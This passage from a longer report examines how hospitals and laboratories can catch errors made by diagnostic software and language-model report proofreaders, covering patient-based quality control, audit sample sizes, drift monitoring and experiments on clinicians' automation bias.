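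Automatic checks could miss an error like that of the faulty HbA1c analysers in England. If a person's true HbA1c is 6.3%, an analyser that reads 5% too high gives 6.6%, above the 6.5% at which doctors usually diagnose diabetes. The rules in *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, written for another maker's analyser, would release that result because it lies between 4.5% and 7.5% and differs from a correct earlier result by less than the 8.5% allowed (the delta limit).

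According to the UK medicines regulator's *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (MHRA, 2025), the reports that revealed the analyser's fault included disagreements between analysers, calibration problems, patients' results over time, and external quality assessment, in which an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories. National figures also showed a change that no single laboratory could have seen in its own results. Type 2 diabetes diagnoses rose by 10,000 in 2024, 4% more than expected, according to the BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*.

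A laboratory can detect analyser errors by tracking the average of its patients' results. Averaging divides the scatter between patients by the square root of the number of patients. In the Beijing hospital data used in *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), creatinine varied by about 32 μmol/L between patients. An average of 400 patients would vary by only 1.6 μmol/L, so an analyser error of 5 μmol/L would stand out. The average is also compared with a fixed target, so a slow drift eventually shows. A delta check can miss the drift because it compares a patient's new result with a previous one, which may have drifted too.

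Hundreds of wrong results may go out before a running average of patients' results moves. Shorter averages react sooner but are noisier. In a simulation, Wei and colleagues added 5.28 μmol/L to one analyser's results, and a conventional running average flagged 6.8% of the affected samples. Restricting the average to departments with similar patients raised the share flagged to 15.6%. Dividing the analyser's average by that of a second analyser, which largely cancelled out changes in the mix of patients, raised it to 28.8% but caused more false alarms. This ratio flagged about 70% when the error was twice as large.

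Yilmaz and colleagues instead counted failed delta checks among the last 20 patients and subtracted the number of falls from the number of rises. The method raised an alarm when the difference passed a limit three times in a row. A sudden 15% error is too small to fail a 19% delta check by itself, but combined with ordinary variation it makes many patients' results fail. The method detected this error after a median of about 30 patients and 18 minutes. It also raised alarms in 8 of 55 batches with no added error. All the batches came from one week, so the laboratory would have had about one false alarm a day. The method would also struggle to detect slow drift, since the typical previous result was only two weeks old.

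Tracking the share of patients who test positive can reveal a fault that control samples miss. *Application and insights on patient-based real-time quality control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bad batch of reagent for a thyroid antibody test at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. Control samples passed twice a day, and the batch had also passed a comparison with the old reagent on ten patients' blood. But among people attending routine health checks, the share testing positive rose from the usual 11% to 30% in June 2024 and 52.5% in July. Staff found tiny clots in the reagent and differences between vials. They replaced the batch, recalled reports and retested patients. At the usual rate, about 3,300 fewer people at health checks would have tested positive over the two months. An alarm set at 17.8%, the upper limit that Ma and colleagues later calculated from earlier months,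 would have gone off in June.

### Proofreading a report

Software cannot check a written report against a reference interval, but it can check whether the report is consistent. Simple rules look for a finding described on the left but listed on the right in the conclusion, or a prostate mentioned in a woman's report. They cannot detect an error that is repeated throughout the report. For example, a draft that puts a pneumothorax on the wrong side in both the description and the conclusion would pass. The fixed rules in the Charité test had a similar limit.

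Language models can also compare meanings. The largest test on real reports appeared in October 2026. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues collected 95,582 X-ray, CT and MRI reports that junior radiologists had drafted and senior radiologists had reviewed at a hospital in Kunming, China. Two other senior radiologists checked the text of the reports and found at least one error in 4.6%, counting typing mistakes and misnumbered conclusions as well as contradictions and references to the wrong side of the body.

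The best of five language models, Alibaba's Qwen3, detected 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of its alerts were correct. That means it raised about 490 false alarms on 91,151 clean reports, or about one in 190. It was weakest on contradictions between the findings and the conclusion, where only 75% of its alerts were correct. On 300 reports that all contained errors, it found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, compared with 45% to 67% for three radiologists. It took about 6 seconds per report, and the radiologists took about a minute.

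Other tests are less flattering:

| Study | Reports | Errors or faulty reports detected | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 95,582 real | 99% | 90% |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* | 1,000 real | Unknown | 6% to 16% |
| Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* | 800 real, before senior review | Unknown | 56.5% |
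| Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* | 1,024 with planted errors | 54% to 66.5% | Not measured |

Kim and colleagues first gave OpenAI's o3 model each of 1,000 reports with a single prompt. It flagged 192 reports, only 12 of which contained a genuine error. They then had one model strip out headers and notes, and a stronger model list possible errors and check its list against the whole report. This cut the flags to 88, of which 14 were right. Nobody read the unflagged reports, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

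Rare errors explain some, but not most, of the gap with Wang's result. If Qwen3 performed as it did in Kunming on a set where 1.4% of reports had errors, about 7 in 10 of its alerts would still be right. Kim's best version raised false alarms on 7.5% of clean reports, about 14 times Qwen3's rate. The studies used different models, languages, prompts and definitions of an error, which for Wang included spelling and punctuation mistakes. Wang's two radiologists also disagreed quite often. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their labels for faulty reports overlapped by 0.79 before they resolved their disagreements, while Qwen3's overlapped with the final labels by 0.94. Another pair of radiologists might well have counted more of Qwen3's alerts as false.

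Planting errors in reports gives a more reliable count of how many are missed. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues had doctors put one error into each copy of 256 German reports, translated into English. GPT-4.1 detected 82% of location errors in CT reports but only 49% in MRI reports, and it missed most physically impossible statements, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain. The two models tested date from before mid-2025 and had no examples or tuned instructions, so newer ones may do better. Every report contained an error, so the test did not measure false alarms.

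Small specialised models are an alternative. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) describes a model with 15 million parameters whose accuracy averaged 94.4% across reports with and without planted contradictions. It raised false alarms on 5.8% of the reports without them. If 4% of real reports contained such a contradiction, about 6 in 10 of the model's alerts would be false.

All these proofreaders check only the text, so they cannot catch a nodule that is on the scan but missing from the report. Wang and colleagues did not grade the errors by severity, so the 4.6% includes both trivial mistakes and dangerous ones.

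Language models can also compare a draft with the signed report, which may be a better way to measure how often drafts are wrong than Northwestern's count of changed words. *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (Verdone, Cardall and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on trainees' drafts of breast-imaging reports and their supervisors' final versions. When asked whether an important finding had been added or left out, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of four specialists on 90.5% of cases. Agreement fell to 78.3% for differences in technical description, where the specialists often disagreed about what mattered. A hospital could run the same comparison on drafts written by software, but it would find only the errors that the signing radiologist had corrected.

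### Cases the software passes to a person

A classifier can be set to give no answer when its score falls in an uncertain middle range. In the earlier example of 10,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them abnormal, a hospital could use the low and high thresholds together. The software would call 8,218 X-rays normal, missing 1 patient with disease, and 182 abnormal, 83 of them correctly. It would leave the other 1,600, including 16 from patients with disease, to a radiologist. A single threshold in the middle would miss 5 patients and raise 495 false alarms.

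Models that write text have no such score, but a similarity measure can sometimes stand in for one. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) tested a language model that rearranged existing reports into templates. Residents found unsupported statements in 5 of 513 X-ray reports and 6 of 407 CT reports. All 11 were among the 30% of reports least similar to their originals, so a person could have found them by checking only that group. A model that drafts a report from an image has no earlier text to compare.

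Letting the software decline uncertain cases works only when it is less certain about the cases it gets wrong. A classifier may give a very low score to a disease that was missing from its training images, and it would then clear the patient with high confidence.

A second, independent reading can reveal some of these confident errors. In the cancer trials described in *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?*, two radiologists separately judge whether a tumour has grown or shrunk, and a third settles specified disagreements by choosing one of their answers. Readers' misses overlap, so if each missed 10% of cases, both would miss more than the 1% expected from unrelated misses. The adjudicator never sees cases that both readers missed.

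A second reading by software takes little effort, but resolving the disagreements can take a lot of work, as in LungIMPACT, where the disagreement rate was 30%. The second reader also has to start from the image rather than the first report.

### Trying software on live cases

Before relying on new software, a hospital can test it on its own scanners, patients and record system in shadow mode, where the software runs but its output doesn't affect care. A laboratory in Çanakkale, Turkey, ran a similar test for about six months before it let software release results. The system marked each result as fit for release or not and recorded the reason. Staff assessed about 1.3 million results this way, and the laboratory switched on the rules one test at a time.

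Shadow mode can uncover faults in the connections between systems. At Northwestern, Huang and colleagues found six pneumothorax flags that did not meet the program's own criteria, because information about the patient's location and earlier scans had reached the record late. A test on archived images would miss this fault because the information would already be in the record.

Measuring sensitivity to a rare finding takes a long time, though. Eleven weeks at Northwestern produced only 33 target cases, so the program's measured sensitivity of 72.7% is compatible with a true figure from about 56% to 85%. Huang and colleagues identified those cases from radiologists' reports, so a pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the program missed would not have counted. Shadow mode also cannot show how clinicians will respond to the program's output, because nobody sees it.

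### Corrections and second readings

After reports go out, the easiest way to spot errors is to track the corrections radiologists add to signed reports. At Northwestern, 0.13% of reports had a correction before radiologists used the drafting software, and 0.14% had one when they used it.

The similar correction rates are weak evidence that quality was unchanged, because only a small share of errors are corrected. If Northwestern's radiologists made critical errors in 3.0% of reports, as the Mayo Clinic's did before the recheck, the 11,980 earlier reports would have contained about 360 critical errors, but they had only 16 corrections. If the drafts had increased errors by half, to 540, Northwestern could have expected about 24 corrections, and chance could easily explain the difference between 16 and 24. Radiologists who trusted the drafts too much might also make more mistakes and correct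 fewer of them.

Hospitals find far more errors when a second radiologist rereads a sample of exams. The best-known scheme for this is the American College of Radiology's RADPEER. The reviewer gives a 1 for agreement, a 2 for an understandable miss, and a 3 for a miss that most radiologists should have avoided. An added "a" means the discrepancy is unlikely to matter to the patient, and a "b" means it is likely to. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* reports that RADPEER discrepancy rates are usually below 10% and that most discrepancies are not clinically significant.

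Discrepancy rates are higher for trainees' provisional reports. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 CT and MRI reports, and 5.6% of the reports had a discrepancy that would alter the patient's care. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* found a 14% rate among 1,250 CT scans, with 3% of cases scored 3b. Neither figure is a fair estimate for signed reports, but unedited software drafts may be more like a trainee's report than a consultant's.

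Reviewers' scores are unreliable. When 21 radiologists scored the same cases in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even in Northwestern's blinded review, raters agreed unanimously on the clinical accuracy of only 61.4% of reports. RADPEER reviewers usually know whose report they are checking, so a junior reviewer may hesitate to mark down a senior colleague.

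Lee (2022) writes in *Pearls and Pitfalls of Peer Learning* that score-based review has not been shown to measure radiologists' performance accurately. Many departments are moving to peer learning, in which colleagues discuss each other's errors. The ACR's *RADPEER* page announces a successor, RADPEER QI, that combines scoring with peer learning. Discussion may well be better for teaching people, but a hospital using software still needs to count the software's errors to decide whether to keep using it.

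### How many cases to audit

An English lung screening provider has a good basic design for counting reporting errors. A different reporter re-reads a random 5% of the scans reported as clear, balanced across sites and reporters, according to *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program*. Patients with clear scans are not scanned again for two years, so an error could otherwise go unnoticed for that long.

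Finding no misses proves less than it seems to. If software misses a finding in 1% of the cases it calls normal, the chance that 300 audited cases contain no miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean audit of 300 therefore still allows a miss rate of nearly 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. As a shortcut, divide 3 by the number of cases:

| Audited cases, no misses found | Miss rate could still be | "Normal" results needed at a 5% sample |
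|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 330 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

One miss in the 3,000 cases would weaken the limit to about 1 in 630. Auditors also overlook some of the software's misses. If they catch only 80%, a hospital needs 3,750 cases with no misses found to claim a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Radiologists in Singapore took two minutes to read a chest X-ray unaided, so reading 3,000 cases at that speed would take 100 hours. A hospital where software clears 100 X-rays a day and 5% are audited would need 600 days to collect that many cases. Several hospitals could pool their cases and finish much sooner, but the combined average could then hide a fault that affects only one hospital's scanner.

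Auditing suspicious cases, such as those where a second program disagrees, finds more errors per hour than auditing a random sample. But suspicious cases are not typical, so their error rate is a poor guide to the software's overall miss rate. A hospital that also wants to estimate the miss rate needs to audit a random sample as well.

### Changed equipment and patients

An audit measures how the software performed on past cases. A new scanner, a software update or a different mix of patients can change its accuracy afterward. To detect such changes, a hospital can track the share of tests that the software flags as abnormal, as Ma and colleagues did with antibody results, and investigate when that share leaves its usual range.

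Monitoring the number of flags works better for detecting false alarms than misses. In the chest X-ray example, the software flags 590 X-rays in every 10,000. A hospital taking 500 a day would see about 30 flags, and chance alone would rarely take the number above 45. If a new scanner doubled the false alarms, the count would rise to about 54, which would stand out within a day or so.

If the new scanner instead cut the software's sensitivity from 95% to 50%, the count would fall only from about 30 a day to 27, because so few patients have the disease. The hospital would need roughly seven weeks of results to distinguish that fall from chance, even if its mix of patients stayed the same, and by then the software would have missed about 110 extra patients.

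Hospitals therefore need to watch the abnormal cases separately. For each scanner, they can track how many of the radiologist's positive findings the software missed. They can also rerun a fixed set of old scans with known answers after every update, which would reveal a change in the software but not in the scanner or the patients. Kazemzadeh and Naderi designed a system that logs the model's version, the radiologist's edits and signs of drift together so that staff could trace a change to its cause, but they have published no results from using it.

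*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* suggests that software can also learn what normal operation looks like and check for drift or swapped samples. It recommends monitoring the number of alerts as well, since staff have to investigate each one.

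## Does a clinician's review catch the software's mistakes?

Audits and monitoring mostly find errors after a report has gone out. Until then, the main safeguard is the clinician who reads the software's output, corrects it and signs the report. In the ECG studies, doctors corrected between 53% and 85% of the false atrial fibrillation labels.

Those figures don't show whether the software made the doctors less accurate, because a doctor who fails to correct a false label might have misread the tracing anyway. To find out, researchers have to control what the software suggests, and several groups have deliberately given clinicians wrong suggestions.

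### Wrong advice on mammograms

Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments, which RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes. They asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in BI-RADS categories, a standard scale of suspicion that helps decide whether a woman needs a biopsy. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed a new AI system had suggested. The system was a simulation. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

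| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct answers fell by three quarters among the least experienced radiologists and by nearly half among the most experienced. The experiment exaggerates the danger in practice, because its suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, much more often than those of software in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The radiologists never read without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how often they would have done better alone.

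*Automation bias in action*, a more recent experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, used a real commercial product and included an unaided reading. The researchers tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, with software that marked suspicious areas. The set was chosen to include many cases the software got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

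On cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With the software, they made 0.44 eye fixations a second instead of 0.47, each lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain the drop in sensitivity. The readers probably looked at many of the same places but were more willing to call them harmless because the software had not marked them.

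The software's false alarms did less damage. On the 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One normal mammogram had marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly flagged it fell from six to two, perhaps because the low scores reassured them. Readers can examine a wrong mark and reject it, but they have more trouble noticing a missing mark, just as they do a finding left out of a draft report.

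### Experience, confidence and time pressure

In a study of aneurysm detection, the software's mistakes influenced experienced radiologists less than residents. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists in Munich read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries, once with software and once without. In half of the scans, the software had marked a harmless loop or branch of an artery as an aneurysm. Without the software, the three residents, who had at most a year of neuroradiology experience, were certain that these spots were not aneurysms in 19 of 30 ratings. With the software, they were certain in only 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without the software.

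The same software also helped the residents, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although that drop could be chance in such a small study. Across all nine readers, reading a scan took 136 seconds with the software and 179 without. Many said they weren't worried about aneurysms the software might miss. The study did not test whether they were right, since it selected scans for false alarms, not misses. Two said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it.

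The stage of training was again the factor that mattered in a breast imaging experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented cases, each with a percentage labelled as the AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and each resident saw only one version of each case. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

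Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the software's estimate was sensible and in 45.3% when it was wrong. In the cancer cases, the figure was 92% with a sensible estimate and 48% with a wrong one. Residents in their last two years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, were right in 90.7% of cases with a sensible estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one. They may have known enough not to need the estimate.

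In a study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents who had put the finding in the right category still followed the wrong estimate on the next step in 19.4% of cases (18 of 93). This shows that someone can describe a finding correctly and then act on bad advice, but there is little reason to think this was the typical mistake. With wrong estimates, the residents chose the right next step 101 times and the right category 93 times, so the opposite mismatch, a wrong category with the right next step, must have been more common, by eight cases. Those totals rule out the paper's report that the opposite mismatch occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, and they weaken its conclusion that treatment decisions are easier to sway than descriptions of a finding.

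Pathologists, who study tissue under the microscope, did much better. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with a model's estimate beside them. The model improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases they gave up a correct estimate for the model's wrong one. Earlier studies in other specialties had found rates of 6% to 11%.

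In their final answers, the pathologists gave almost as much weight to the model's estimate as to their own earlier estimate. An expert who first said 30% and then saw a model's figure of 60% would tend to end up around 45%. Averaging two independent estimates is usually sensible, and it helped here, but it makes the expert less accurate when the model is badly wrong. The pathologists had a time limit on half of the images. Their answers were overturned no more often under the limit, but they relied on the model more and made larger errors when it was wrong.

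Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and found that it reduced their accuracy about equally. A trainee's mistaken draft might therefore mislead a consultant as much as a model's would, though a model can write far more drafts.

### Evidence of gain

Large trials have found that software helps. The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening in which software decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and supported their reading. According to Sánchez, radiologists using the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading work. Because the extra cancers might have been harmless, the trial also counted cancers that came to light between screening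 rounds, which were no more common with the software (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

That sensitivity already accounts for any cancers that the radiologists missed because the software had given those cancers a low score. If the effect that Taib and colleagues measured also occurred in Sweden, the software's help with other cancers more than made up for it.

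The largest comparison of drafted reports comes from Aidoc, the company whose aneurysm software Northwell tested. Its First Read software, which is still investigational, drafts whole reports from the images. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives the results, which the company released on 30 November. Aidoc calls the method peer review, meaning that other radiologists re-read the examinations and graded the original reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, not that a journal's referees approved the study. The reviewers were subspecialists who did not know which reports had started as drafts, and they covered more than 20,000 cases.

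| | Read with First Read | Read without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewers agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter to the patient | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewers agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter to the patient | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The software was associated with one fewer important discrepancy in every 50 CT scans and every 67 chest X-rays. The important discrepancies include any that the software introduced and the radiologist failed to correct, so as far as the reviewers could tell, such errors affected at most 2.4% of CT reports and 3.3% of chest X-ray reports. This is evidence that radiologists were not signing large numbers of bad drafts.

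Aidoc, which makes the software, describes the study as preliminary. Blinding stops reviewers from favouring one group of reports, but the two groups of patients may still have differed. If radiologists used the drafts more for straightforward scans, those reports would have had fewer discrepancies anyway. The reviewers also considered most disagreements important, whereas most are minor in ordinary RADPEER reviews, so the percentages aren't comparable with those from other hospitals.

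*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller trial in China in which two junior radiologists reported the chest X-ray of each of 296 patients, one with a model's draft and one without. Because both reports covered the same patient, differences between patients could not skew the comparison. Experts gave the assisted reports a mean quality score of 4.36 and the unassisted ones 4.12. The standard deviation of the scores was also lower with drafts, at 0.50 compared with 0.80, which suggests that the drafts mainly prevented poor reports. Radiologists took 18.3% less time to write reports with a draft.

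At least three of the experts preferred the assisted report for 54.3% of patients, but preferred the unedited draft to the junior radiologist's own report for only 30.4%, so the juniors must have improved on the drafts. A senior radiologist corrected and finalised every report before it reached a doctor. The trial therefore shows that drafts help supervised juniors, but not that juniors can safely sign reports alone. Bai and colleagues did not report how often the juniors accepted a wrong statement. At Northwestern, where radiologists edited and signed the drafts themselves, accuracy was unchanged.

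Radiologists also catch many of the software's misses in daily work. Northwell compared its radiologists with Aidoc's software on 32,501 CT scans for clots in the lungs. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the two agreed on 97.8% of the scans. An earlier account of the study, AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, gives 3,137 scans with a clot. Only the radiologist found the clot in 12.5% of these, or about 390 patients, and only the software found it in 3%, or about 94. As with the aneurysms, the count leaves out any clots that both missed, and nobody knows whether the radiologists would have found more if they had never had the software.

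### When help turns to harm

The experiments and the trials do not contradict each other, because they differ in how often the software was wrong. If w is the share of wrong suggestions, then:

accuracy with software = (1 − w) × accuracy when the suggestion is right + w × accuracy when it is wrong

For the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography study, accuracy with the software is 79.7% minus 59.9 points times w, the share of cases the software gets wrong. Their accuracy without software is unknown, but if it was 70%, the software helps until w reaches 9.7 ÷ 59.9, or about 16%, and lowers their accuracy beyond that.

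| Wrong suggestions | Inexperienced readers' accuracy | Very experienced readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| 5% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| 16% | 70.1% | 76.4% |
| 30% | 61.7% | 71.3% |

The 16% limit depends heavily on the assumed 70%, because more accurate clinicians need more accurate software. The limit would be 8% if the inexperienced readers were right 75% of the time without software, and 33% if they were right 60% of the time. For the very experienced readers, an unaided accuracy of 80% would put the limit at 6%.

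Measured error rates can be above or below the limit, depending on which cases are counted. In the lung clot study, the software was wrong on roughly 1.7% of all scans, and its known mistakes in Northwell's aneurysm study came to about 2% of scans. But 22% of its aneurysm alarms were false. An inexperienced radiologist who followed alarms as readily as the readers in the 2023 study followed suggestions could do worse on flagged scans than without the software. This comparison is only illustrative, because mammogram categories and aneurysm alarms are different tasks.

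In screening, nearly everyone is healthy, so it makes more sense to do the calculation for cancers alone. Suppose that software misses 15 of every 100 cancers and that readers' sensitivity on those 15 drops by 32 points, as it did for Taib's readers. The readers would then miss 4.8 more cancers, and to make up for this they would need to find 4.8 more among the other 85, a gain of 5.6 points. When disease is rare, the overall share of correct suggestions doesn't show this trade-off, because most of the suggestions are about healthy people.

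The formula also treats every case as equally hard. Software tends to go wrong on difficult images, which clinicians would often misread without help, so wrong suggestions probably cause fewer extra errors than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that readers' trust stays constant. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers used software that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands. Always answering "normal" would have scored just as well. The participants' trust in the software fell as they used it, although they saw only three examinations each. Clinicians who use a program that is right 98 times out of 100 have much less reason to become suspicious.

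### Reading first and seeing the output second

The obvious remedy is for clinicians to reach their own conclusion before they see the software's. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) tested this order in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, with 231 emergency doctors in Turkey and 20 chest X-rays. The doctors first said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then saw the software's marks and said whether they would order a CT scan. For the five subtle cases, they initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times. After seeing the mark, they said they would order a CT in 211 of these (62.2%).

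In the remaining 128 cases, the doctors did not order a CT despite a correct alarm. The study included only X-rays that the software had read correctly, so it shows how well doctors accept good advice but not whether reading the X-ray first protects them from bad advice. Almost a third of the doctors' paired answers were also logically inconsistent, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

Reading a test before seeing the software's result does not stop people from deferring to the software. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that the residents changed the category in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. When only their confidence changed, they gave trust in the AI as the reason 83.4% of the time, rather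 than anything they saw on a second look. A signed report that is worded more confidently may then look as if it was checked more carefully.

Li and Wang recommend recording the clinician's first decision, the software's result and the final decision. A hospital could then count how often the software turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse. However, a draft saves time because the radiologist doesn't start from nothing, and a radiologist who has to write a full opinion before opening the draft loses most of the time saved.

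An automatic check can instead compare the radiologist's report with the software's result after sign-off. In *Cross-Check QA*, Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood (2023) set up an alert for urgent CT scans when the report was negative, the software's result was positive and the radiologist had never opened that result. Among more than 111,000 scans, this happened 46 times, and a review of the images confirmed a missed finding in 26. The check adds little work, at about one extra review per 2,400 scans. However, it only catches findings that the software detected, and it misses errors where the radiologist saw a wrong result and agreed with it.

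### Warnings, test cases and time

Dratsch suggested that software should show how confident it is in each answer so that users know when to be wary, but the evidence is discouraging. Rainey and colleagues showed participants a heatmap of the area that had influenced the software, and a diagnosis with a percentage confidence. Both helped, except when the software was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

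Doubt alone may not be enough to protect clinicians either. The breast imaging residents gave the wrong risk estimates a median confidence of 2 out of 5, against 4 for the sensible ones, so many sensed that something was wrong. The early-stage residents still made worse decisions. Sánchez reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those whose suggestions had no planted errors. The course therefore did not fully protect them, but the trial could not test whether it helped because every participant had taken it.

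Hospitals could also slip drafts with known errors into the normal queue and count how many the radiologist corrects. None of these studies included this in routine work, and the results would be hard to interpret for individual radiologists. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. With 600 planted errors shared among 30 radiologists, the department's average would be accurate to within about 4 percentage points. Staff would have to remove every planted error before the report reached the treating doctor, since any they missed could harm a patient.

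Whether reviewers catch a planted error also depends on the kind of error. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules, and 83% failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule. Radiologists who reliably correct a planted "left" that should be "right" may still overlook a finding they weren't asked to look for.

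Rosbach's finding that pathologists relied more on the model when rushed indirectly supports protecting time for review. None of these experiments compared departments with and without a minimum reading time. A minimum would rule out the 12-second readings that the radiologists in Singapore gave X-rays the software had classed as normal, but a radiologist can spend a minute on an image without questioning the software's draft. A minimum would also reduce the time savings that persuaded the hospital to buy the software.

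### Loss of skill

All of these remedies depend on clinicians still being able to read the test without help. The main evidence that this ability may fade comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible polyps on the screen. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it.

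Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before to 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

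Three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill, so they may instead have become used to waiting for the software to mark something. The later patients may also have differed from the earlier ones, perhaps because doctors reserved the software for certain cases, although the difference remained after adjustment for several factors. One before-and-after study cannot establish the cause, and this one did not test whether the effect lasts or occurs in radiology.

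If unaided skill declines, the software will appear more valuable than it is. In the mammography example, a fall in unaided accuracy from 70% to 65% would raise the break-even share of wrong suggestions from 16% to about 25%, even though the software had not improved. A hospital therefore needs to measure its clinicians' unaided accuracy before it introduces the software and at intervals afterward. Trainees have no earlier skill level to return to. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* argues that just telling residents to adopt the tools doesn't teach them how to work with them.

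### What sign-off can and cannot guarantee

A signature means that a named clinician has accepted responsibility for the report. The review before signing also gives the hospital a chance to catch mistakes before anyone acts on them, and the clinician may know things that the software does not, such as a recent operation. The share of errors that the reviewer must correct depends on the quality of the drafts. To match the original reports in the Mayo Clinic comparison, a radiologist would have needed to correct 35% of the critical errors in the unedited drafts without adding any. Using the error counts from the senior radiologists' recheck, the figure is 61%.

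Given how doctors have performed when reviewing ECG printouts, a catch rate of 61% is plausible but far from certain. ECG labels are also easier to check than drafts, because the doctor checks one statement against one tracing, while many of a good draft's errors are omissions.

As with the ECG labels, the signature does not show whether the clinician formed an independent opinion. Records of the clinician's first decision, the time spent on the image and any edits would help, but a lack of edits proves little because a correct draft needs none.

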